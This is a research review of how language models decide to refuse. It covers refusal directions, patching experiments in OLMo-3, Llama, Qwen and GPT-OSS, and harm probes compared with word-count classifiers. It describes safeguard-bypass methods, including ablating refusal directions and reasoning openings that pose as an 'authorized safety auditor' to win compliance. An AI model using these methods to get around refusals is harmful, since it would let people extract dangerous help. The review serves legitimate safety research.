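Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some features matter only after others have been suppressed. They searched the same two models for features whose removal stops refusals and found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama, of which 1,656 and 77 were inactive on the harmful prompts. When the researchers removed only the active features instead of all of them, the number of prompts that the models answered fell from about 284 to 103 of 861 in Gemma, and from about 603 to 372 in Llama. Removing a feature should have an effect only if it is active, so the inactive features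 must have become active once the others were gone.

Such backups complicate the evidence from both attribution graphs and ablations. An attribution graph leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, so it can show which features contributed to a refusal but not which others would have taken over if those had been ablated. And if a model still refuses after an ablation, the ablated features may still have caused the original refusal. It's less clear what the backup features represent. Most of those that Prakash and colleagues found had labels related to programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. The search kept features that affected the probability of "I" as the first word, so many may support ordinary grammar rather than a judgment about the request.

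### Traces in newer work

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, examined the last part of the path, where a refusal becomes words. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to break down a small model's refusal direction, and found features for tone and style, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening word, and that word carried the causal effect. This favours the output claim for that direction. But the researchers ranked the features by correlation, partly by comparing refusals with wrong answers. That comparison is suited to distinguishing declining from guessing, so the absence of harm features is weak evidence about how the model handles dangerous requests.

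Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from this kind of trace. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what happens inside them. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Attribution graphs lose information at every internal step, so they would probably explain less of a refusal in such a model than they did in Haiku.

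## What the refusal decision reads in OLMo-3 and three other models

The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced refusals back to features for particular dangers, but they didn't show how much of a model's moral knowledge its refusals use. A chat model can usually tell that returning a lost wallet is right and cheating a friend is wrong. Its refusals could draw on this knowledge or on a much narrower signal that a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 7B by copying parts of the model's activations from one request to another. Most of what drives refusal in that model seemed to lie outside the directions for moral content. Results for three other models were mixed.

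### Moral content, refusal and judgment

Reblitz-Richardson found directions for moral content by comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones, using three datasets of short stories, fables and everyday statements. In one illustrative pair, the moral text has a woman return extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and the neutral text has her count her change before leaving the shop. Each dataset gave one difference-in-means direction at the tokens of the text, and the three directions span the moral subspace. The main experiment used a larger subspace with up to 16 directions, which capture the main ways moral texts differ from their neutral partners.

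Two other directions serve as measurements. The refusal direction is the average activation on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. The judgment direction comes from comparing activations just before the model approves of something with activations just before it disapproves. Both use activations at the decision token, a template token just before the assistant's turn.

### Request twins and interchange patching

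Request twins are two requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one asks for help embezzling an employer's funds without getting caught, and the other asks for help handling the funds honestly. In interchange patching, a researcher runs the model on both twins, replaces activations from one with those from the other, and measures how the rest of the computation changes. Patching can show what the refusal decision depends on because it changes the content that leads to the response, whereas ablating a refusal direction interferes with the response itself.

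The patch can replace the whole activation or only its extent along chosen directions. The transfer coefficient is the share of the full effect that a partial patch reproduces:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of patching } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of patching the whole activation}}.$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first inside the moral subspace and the second outside it. The harmless twin is at (1, 1) and the harmful twin is at (5, 4). Later layers compute a refusal signal and a judgment signal. The refusal signal is the first coordinate plus four times the second, and the judgment signal is three times the first plus twice the second.

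| Activation | Refusal signal | Judgment signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless twin, (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Moral coordinate patched, (5, 1) | 9 | 17 |
| Both coordinates patched, (5, 4) | 21 | 23 |

The full patch raises the refusal signal by 16 and the partial patch raises it by 4, so the transfer to refusal is 0.25. For judgment, the increases are 18 and 12, so the transfer is 0.67. The moral coordinate changes by the same amount in both cases, but judgment depends on it much more than refusal does.

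### Sixteen moral directions in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson pooled 42 pairs of requests, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication, and widened the patch from one moral direction to 16.

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) | Transfer to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
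| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Transfer to judgment kept rising as more directions were patched, while transfer to refusal levelled off after three. Even patching all 16 left out about 76% of the effect on refusal, which must come from outside the moral subspace. Patching random directions had almost no effect, no matter how many were used.

Patching a single harmfulness direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, slightly more than patching all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm that only partly overlaps with moral content. The result gives some support to prediction (c) of the compression claim, because changing one representation of harm changed the refusal signal across requests on different subjects.

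But a transfer of 0.33 leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. The rest could come from signals for particular kinds of harm, from the topic, or from wording that differs between the twins. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so it provides more evidence about what has little effect on refusal in OLMo-3 than about what mainly determines it.

Moral content other than harm may also affect refusal somewhat. Patching the moral subspace with its harm component removed still shifted refusal about half as much as patching the whole subspace, but this effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.

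Patching the direction that accounts for the most variation between moral and neutral texts barely affected refusal or judgment. A low effective rank, as measured in earlier sections, therefore doesn't show which directions a model uses.

### Weaknesses of the OLMo-3 result

The difference between the two curves is statistically uncertain. The paper gives an interval for only one such gap, from a related comparison that patched the whole moral subspace. That gap was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. Reblitz-Richardson had expected this uncertainty, based on a calculation made before the experiment, and estimates that about 140 pairs would resolve it. There is better evidence that refusal levels off, since this happened in both runs, but the 19 new pairs were too few to be conclusive on their own.

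The judgment and refusal curves may also come from different pairs of requests. The main text describes both as results of the same patches, but an appendix attributes the judgment figures to a set of "compositional" twins that all the runs shared. If the pairs differ, the choice of requests could account for some of the gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the layer. The figures in the table come from layer 16. At layer 12, transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of only 0.10.

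OLMo-3 also rarely refuses in the test that varied a user's intent most directly. The requests had five levels of severity, from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale, and the model refused only about 17% of those at the highest level. It refuses harmful requests more often elsewhere, including 57.5% of those in another set. Reblitz-Richardson argues that weak sensitivity to intent is to be expected if refusal depends on a superficial harm signal. However, the patching experiment measured movement along the refusal direction instead of replies, so the changes it found may be too small to make this model refuse.

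*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that patching part of an activation can also create effects that don't occur in normal operation. Suppose the harmful twin is at (2, 0), the harmless one is at (0, 0), and later layers ignore the first coordinate but respond strongly to the second. Patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching only along the diagonal moves the harmless twin to (1, 1), which activates a pathway that neither request uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which patching one direction changed a model's output more than patching the entire residual stream did.

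This problem probably has little influence on the OLMo-3 result. Reblitz-Richardson computed the moral directions from texts and didn't train them to produce an effect. In the original run, the effects of patching the moral subspace and patching everything else added up to 110% of the full effect, with an interval that includes 100%. Large artificial effects would tend to push that sum far above 100%.

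### The narrow channel at the decision token

Activations at the decision token occupy few dimensions in all four models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measures this with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If three components have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variance lies along one of them.

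| Model | Decision token | Last token of the text | Average over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | not measured | not measured |

(Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raises the figure for GPT-OSS to 12.8, which is the one the paper emphasizes.)

A narrow channel is unsurprising at the decision token. All information about the request has to reach that token through attention, and much of it may not be needed to choose the first word of the reply. We would therefore expect refusal to look low-dimensional there even if the model represented harm in many dimensions elsewhere. This weakens any argument for compression that relies on activations from the template.

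The narrow channel also makes some measurements at the decision token meaningless. For example, a small projection of the refusal direction onto the moral subspace isn't evidence that refusal lacks moral content, because directions known to be moral also score low. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by leaving each known moral direction out in turn and measuring how much of its length lay inside the subspace formed by the rest. These directions had projections of only 0.40–0.47, while random directions with realistic variances reached 0.56.

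Comparing the refusal and judgment directions directly avoids this problem, because both come from the decision token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values as active separation, but unrelated directions could also produce the OLMo-3 result. In 15 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.26 in absolute value, and it is below 0.10 for nearly three in ten pairs.

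An ablation suggests that moral judgment and refusal are at least somewhat related. Removing the judgment direction at layer 16 raised OLMo-3's refusals from 62 to 74 of 100 harmful requests, while removing random directions changed nothing. This could mean that moral judgment feeds into refusal, or only that the judgment direction lies close to something that does. Removing the refusal direction in the same way made the model refuse 33 requests it had previously answered and answer 17 it had previously refused, although editing the same kind of direction out of its weights had stopped refusals completely. A direction's apparent role can therefore depend on how and where a researcher removes it.

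A model with a low participation ratio, like one with a low effective rank, can still contain information about particular harms. Howard and colleagues could identify ten kinds of harm at the last prompt token in Qwen2.5 7B, the model with the lowest ratio in the table.

Many parts of the model write to the narrow channel used for refusal. In OLMo-3, the attention head with the largest specific contribution to refusal accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the refusal direction. None of the ten leading heads clearly carried either moral content or harm. This fits Arditi and colleagues' difficulty in finding individual components responsible for refusal, even though a single direction controlled it.

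### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The interchange experiment gave different results in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Harm direction alone, transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

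In Llama, patching the moral subspace reproduced most of the effect on refusal, slightly more than it did for judgment. Patching the harm direction alone reproduced less. Reblitz-Richardson also built a harm subspace with four directions to check whether "broad moral content" was just harm in several dimensions. The harm subspace captured 0.21 of the moral directions that affected refusal, while a subspace built from positive and negative sentiment captured 0.24. By this measure, harm doesn't explain the difference from OLMo-3.

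Ablation independently supports a link between refusal and moral judgment in Llama. Ablating its refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 47.5% and its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while random ablations left accuracy at about 0.75. In OLMo-3, the same procedure eliminated refusals without harming moral judgment. If Llama's refusals depend on broad moral content, it might also refuse requests involving a danger its trainers never considered, provided it represents that danger as wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

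The choice of layer matters for Llama too. Removing harmful content reduced its refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, so the refusal decision seems to be made before layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 for the comparison because it comes before that point, but acknowledges that other layers would also have qualified.

Qwen's result is unresolved. Its refusals seem to depend on more than the single harm direction. The gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, but with only 19 pairs, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero.

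GPT-OSS-20B has no interchange result, so the evidence that its refusals depend on harm is only correlational. At the instruction token, the refusal and harm directions have a cosine similarity of 0.977, but a high value was almost unavoidable because the two directions come from overlapping sets of prompts. In the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller, the refusal direction has a similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. No single direction controlled refusal cleanly in this model. The most effective one removed refusals in 88% of cases, but only by making the replies incoherent.

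The opening of GPT-OSS's reasoning also affected whether it refused. Reblitz-Richardson wrote this opening and let the model continue. Openings that described a harmless request as potentially dangerous produced refusals in all seven cases. Openings that defended a harmful request, for example by describing the user as an authorized safety auditor, produced compliance in six of ten cases, and in five of ten in a repeat. The decision is therefore not yet fixed when the reasoning begins. Because these openings added claims about the user and the consequences, they may have changed the model's assessment of the harm rather than how it acts on that assessment.

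### Refusal before and after chat training

The moral subspace in OLMo-3 formed during pretraining. After 1,000 steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, and this rose to 0.999. Refusal has a much weaker precursor. The refusal directions of the base and finished models have a similarity of 0.155, about twice what random directions with realistic variances reach. Noisy estimates can't explain the low value, because repeated estimates of each direction agree almost perfectly. Across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the similarity to the finished model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the precursor wasn't gradually turning into that direction.

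Reblitz-Richardson contrasts a similarity of 0.155 for the refusal direction with 0.999 for the moral subspace, which exaggerates the difference. The 0.999 compares checkpoints within pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the models before and after chat training. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the moral subspace's similarity with its pretrained version, to 0.757, so the fair comparison is between 0.757 and 0.155. That gap is still large, but some of it could come from the choice of token, because the moral directions come from ordinary text and the refusal direction comes from a chat template that a base model may not use in the same way.

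An earlier study, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions, and both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had assumed that base models don't refuse. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction in the base model produced refusals, and ablating it removed them. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that the base models already have.

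In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse transfer, using the base model's refusal direction to control the chat model. The table gives the percentage of requests that the chat models refused.

| Chat model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, chat direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated | Harmless, chat direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
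|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, ablating it removed most refusals, although Du and colleagues describe that transfer as unsuccessful too. Much of the refusal mechanism in Qwen's chat model may therefore come from pretraining.

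Both studies could be right if chat training keeps the base model's refusal mechanism and adds a stronger one. Suppose a harmful request is at (1, 0) in the base model and at (1, 2) in the chat model, where the second coordinate represents the new mechanism. Harmless requests are at (0, 0) in both models. The base model refuses when the first coordinate is above 0.9, and the chat model refuses when the coordinates add up to more than 1.5.

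The chat direction, (1, 2), then controls both models. Adding it to a harmless request makes either model refuse. Ablating it from a harmful request leaves (0.8, −0.4) in the base model and (0, 0) in the chat model, so neither refuses. The base direction, (1, 0), controls only the base model. In the chat model, adding it to a harmless request gives a total of 1, too low for a refusal. Ablating it from a harmful request leaves a total of 2, so the chat model still refuses. A direction can therefore transfer from the chat model to the base model even if chat training created most of the chat model's refusal mechanism.

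It is also unclear whether refusal in a "base" model comes from ordinary text. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe material out of its pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is a better test because nearly all its data predates ChatGPT. Its base version still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, and ablating a single direction didn't stop the refusals. Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13%. Ordinary text seems to be enough for a model to learn that people sometimes decline requests, but perhaps not enough to produce the refusal mechanism found in chat models.

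Later training changes that mechanism in ways that depend on the method. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* studied a family of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters and found that the base model hardly refused, but that the model had a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning. The direction changed little in later stages, though ablating it at those stages removed more refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with three methods and found that each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from training on written reasoning about safety. What refusal depends on may therefore vary with how developers train a model, even when they start from the same base model.

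## Whether the harmfulness signal tracks meaning or wording

The patching experiments in OLMo-3 used a harmfulness direction obtained by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. These prompts usually differ in wording as well as in danger, so the direction may track words like "bomb" and "steal" more than anything dangerous requests have in common. Prediction (b) of the compression claim requires a signal that persists when the same danger is expressed in different words. The signal should also stay low when a harmless request contains alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about closing a program.

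### Accurate probes in an untrained network

Maruyama and Pace traced directions for seven kinds of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B and tested how well each one separated new harmful prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts. The AUROC was already around 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were almost random and the model couldn't have learned what harm is.

A random network can support such a probe because it gives each word its own random vector. These vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so an activation that mixes them still reflects which words the prompt contains. If "kill" and "cocaine" occur only in the harmful prompts, a direction can separate the prompts containing those words from the harmless ones.

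Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts to reduce this cue. In early checkpoints, the AUROC for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, still above chance. For violence and privacy violation, it stayed close to its maximum even at initialization, so the paraphrased prompts must have kept some other cue. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was high on the paraphrased prompts too. Only the improvement over the randomly initialized network can be attributed to learning, and the AUROC for violence and privacy violation had little room to improve.

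A probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts using a cue as trivial as punctuation. Every request in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, ends with a full stop, while most Alpaca instructions don't. Punctuation alone would have separated the two collections almost perfectly, so *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) removed final punctuation before training any probes.

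### Harmless prompts with the phrasing of harmful ones

*False Sense of Security* examined which cues probes learn in chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate.

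The researchers then used GPT-4o to make two harmless versions of each harmful prompt. The cleaned version keeps the sentence structure but replaces the harmful content, so "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". The paraphrased version rewords the cleaned prompt. A probe that tracks harm should classify both as harmless. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified correctly.

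| Model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes misclassified at least 73% of the cleaned prompts as harmful, but made far fewer mistakes when the same harmless content was written in a different form. They also misclassified 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, many of which contain alarming words. The paper concludes that probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

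These results are better evidence about the probes than about the models. Suppose a model has one axis for harm and another for phrasing typical of harmful prompts. The harmful training prompts are at (1, 3) and the harmless Alpaca prompts are at (0, 0). The difference-in-means is then (1, 3), so a prompt's score is its harm coordinate plus three times its phrasing coordinate. The harmful training prompts score 10 and the harmless ones score 0, so the threshold is the midpoint, 5.

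| New prompt | Activation | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical phrasing | (1, 3) | 10 | Harmful |
| Harmful, unusual phrasing | (1, 0) | 1 | Harmless |
| Cleaned | (0, 3) | 9 | Harmful |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |

The probe makes the same mistakes as real probes, even though this model represents harm perfectly. It fails because its training data contained no harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. The second row would also explain why probes often fail on new collections. One probe in Gemma 3 27B was 99.4% accurate on the collections it was trained on but flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

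Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also be low even when the ranking is correct. In the example, the harmful prompt still scores higher than its cleaned version, by 10 to 9, so the AUROC for that pair is 1. Maruyama and Pace tested their Olmo directions on the same cleaned prompts and measured AUROC instead of accuracy. It was near chance in the random network and broadly rose with training, so the trained model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless content in the same phrasing, at least to some extent. With the paraphrased prompts, AUROC was again high early in training, because paraphrasing had made the harmless prompts structurally different from the harmful ones.

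The researchers also asked the models to classify prompts from four collections as safe or unsafe, and the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. The paper infers that the models understand harm in a way the probes fail to use. The result is moderate evidence for this. The models had no labelled examples to learn from, so they couldn't exploit a quirk such as punctuation. But they could have relied on alarming words, and the test used the original prompts instead of the cleaned ones.

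### Text-only classifiers on matched prompts

A better test of a probe is to compare it with a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal whether they are harmful. Text-only classifiers usually represent each prompt with TF-IDF, which counts its words and gives more weight to rare ones.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where the harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On prompt types absent from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88–0.93 in four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The probes' advantage over text-only classification was 0.15–0.20 on XSTest but only 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. On OR-Bench they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to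 how harmful a prompt sounds.

Matching prompts by topic is a harder test. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subject, such as spreading malware and analysing it. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on ordinary prompts but 0.70–0.86 on 70 matched pairs. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same data fell to 0.54 on the pairs, close to chance. The activations therefore carried a distinction that word counts did not capture, but it was too weak to act on. At its original threshold, the probe for a Llama model flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

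When Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, those trained on activations reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. But TF-IDF reached 0.955 after the same training, and the activations added no measurable information beyond the text. The high scores therefore do not establish that the models represent the difference between harmful and legitimate work, because two requests on the same topic can still differ in wording, such as "deploy" and "analyse".

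How much activations add to word counts also depends on the property being detected. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone detected toxic text and jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.90–0.98. For sentiment they reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that reads activations, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine. Probes also did much better than TF-IDF in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which looked for conversations with serious consequences. Harmful requests in standard collections seem closer to toxic text, because their vocabulary is usually enough to identify them. A probe that relies on this vocabulary will make predictable mistakes, such as flagging harmless requests that use the same words. Most of the probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026)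 flagged harmless questions about *Plague Inc.*, a video game about spreading a disease.

### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Even a probe that outperforms word counts may not be detecting harm. Models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so a probe can score well by predicting the refusal. Mishra and colleagues describe a harm score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture of two signals,

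$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon.$$

$J$ is a judgment of the request, which depends on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. $P$ is a plan, which depends on how likely the model is to refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. A score that mostly reflects the plan can't serve as an independent check on the model, because wording that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score. Researchers can't measure $a$ and $b$ directly, because the plan depends on many of the same features as the judgment.

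A correlation between the score and refusals doesn't show whether the score tracks meaning or wording. Among harmful prompts, scores from Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, predicted which ones a model refused with an AUROC of 0.71 at the instruction token. But a TF-IDF classifier, which has no access to the model, reached 0.62, because the wording of some requests makes every model more likely to refuse them.

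Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models on requests that one model refuses and another answers. Suppose model A refuses requests 1 and 2 and answers 3 and 4, while model B does the opposite. The table gives invented harm scores from A's activations and two possible sets of scores from B's.

| Request | Refused by | A's score | B's score, same judgment | B's score, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
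| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A's scores put three of the four refused–answered pairs in the right order, so their AUROC for A's refusals is 0.75. If B's scores are identical, they must do badly at predicting B's refusals, and their AUROC is 0.25. If B's scores follow its own plan, as in the last column, their AUROC is 0.75. The disagreement statistic adds the two values and subtracts 1:

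$$\Pi = \text{AUROC}_A + \text{AUROC}_B - 1.$$

It is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Any score that doesn't depend on the model gives 0, even if it predicts refusals well in general. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that each model's reply opens with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry". This direct measure of the plan to refuse gave about 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another.

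One study tested 38 readers, which are methods of turning activations into a harm score, on 15 chat models. Half of the readers used the instruction token and half used the template token. On 1,048 prompts in their original wording, Latent Guard's median statistic was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. At the template token, the early layers were as independent of refusal as the instruction token was, and the link to refusal appeared about halfway through the network.

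This confirms Zhao and colleagues' separation of the two tokens in many more models, and with better labels. Zhao and colleagues had sorted some requests by how models responded without the chat template. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this step, removing the template mostly made the replies incoherent and didn't increase compliance. The number of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B seemed to answer rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these replies that were genuine answers fell from 88% to 10%. The drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that refusal forms at the template tokens.

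A low statistic doesn't prove that a score is pure judgment, because any part of the plan that all models share would cancel out, just as a shared judgment does.

### Harm scores on reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 prompts with misleading wording to test whether the instruction-token signal tracks meaning or wording. The harmful prompts contain slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The harmless ones use the same jailbreak tactics or contain a few alarming words, as in a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay.

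The table compares medians across the 15 models. Each detector could flag only as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about one in twenty. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts the detector caught under that limit. All the detectors except the published version of Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same 4,000 examples.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
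|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, 4,000 examples | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, one hidden layer | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |

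(Latent Guard and the probes read the instruction token.)

TF-IDF ranked prompts by harmfulness better than the published Latent Guard did in every model. Latent Guard was at a disadvantage because it learns from only 200 examples, but giving it 20 times as many barely improved it. A probe that picks one layer and learns its own weights did much better than Latent Guard, so the instruction token holds more information about harm than Latent Guard extracts.

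The better probes only tied with classifiers that use sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Mishra and colleagues infer that the instruction-token signal mostly tracks wording, but "wording" is broad here because sentence embeddings capture a good deal of meaning. The tie therefore doesn't imply that the signal just detects alarming words, though it does suggest that a chat model's activations offer little that a much smaller text model can't provide.

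Requests with persuasive arguments are the main exception. On these, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the equivalent embedding classifier, with a clear advantage in all 15 models. This gives some support to prediction (b), because the signal persisted through a change of framing that caused a text-only method to make errors. The probe showed this advantage only with the full 4,000 examples, and Latent Guard never showed it.

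Zhao and colleagues found that Latent Guard caught far more persuasive requests than Llama Guard 3. The conflict comes from thresholds. Llama Guard 3 ranks these requests well, but at its normal threshold it flags only 11% of persuasive requests whose plain versions it flags. Mishra and colleagues set their own detectors' thresholds using ordinary prompts. These detectors flagged many disguised harmful requests that the models had answered, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, but they also flagged about a third of the harmless reworded prompts. The models refused 4.5% of those harmless prompts.

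### A better detector that copies the refusal

At the template token, the published Latent Guard caught a median of 43.9% of the harmful prompts across models, compared with 32.1% for refusal. The median improvement within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points, since the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Latent Guard did clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

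However, this score follows the refusal decision, with a disagreement statistic of 0.42 on the reworded prompts. A refusal direction built with Arditi and colleagues' method detected nearly the same number of harmful prompts. A linear probe at the template token got worse with more harm-labeled training examples. It beat refusal by 8.2 points with 200 examples but trailed it by 2.5 points with 4,000, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the token mainly encoded a judgment of harm, more of these examples should have improved the probe.

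The same pattern holds across all 38 readers. Those with a statistic of 0.18 or less improved on refusal by at most 3 points, and the rest, all at 0.25 or more, improved on it by 4 to 10 points.

The score can outperform the refusal it copies because refusal is measured as yes or no, while the score also registers near-refusals. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase. When asked for statistics about unintelligent blondes, Qwen3 8B replied that no credible evidence supports the claim, and this counted as an answer. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts that models had "answered", only 13 replies gave harmful help. However, the sample wasn't limited to prompts that the detector flagged, and models fully complied with some flagged prompts, including a badly misspelled request for a fake news story about an earthquake in Tokyo, so it is unclear how much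 of the improvement comes from near-refusals.

The request to list synonyms for "murder" shows both kinds of error. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it at the instruction token only, probably because it contained the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the template token only, so the score matched the model's mistaken refusal.

### Refusals with and without alarming words

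The models' behaviour gives some evidence that the signal isn't purely verbal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they used alarming words. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 100% of the harmful prompts with or without alarming words, 59% of the harmless prompts with them and 8% of the harmless prompts without them. Since a rate of 100% could hide an effect of the words, Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without them and 12% of harmless prompts with them. Individual trigger words therefore explain little of these models' refusals of harmful requests. But both groups of harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones came from other collections, so the refusals could still depend on the kind of phrasing that probes picked up in *False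 Sense of Security*.

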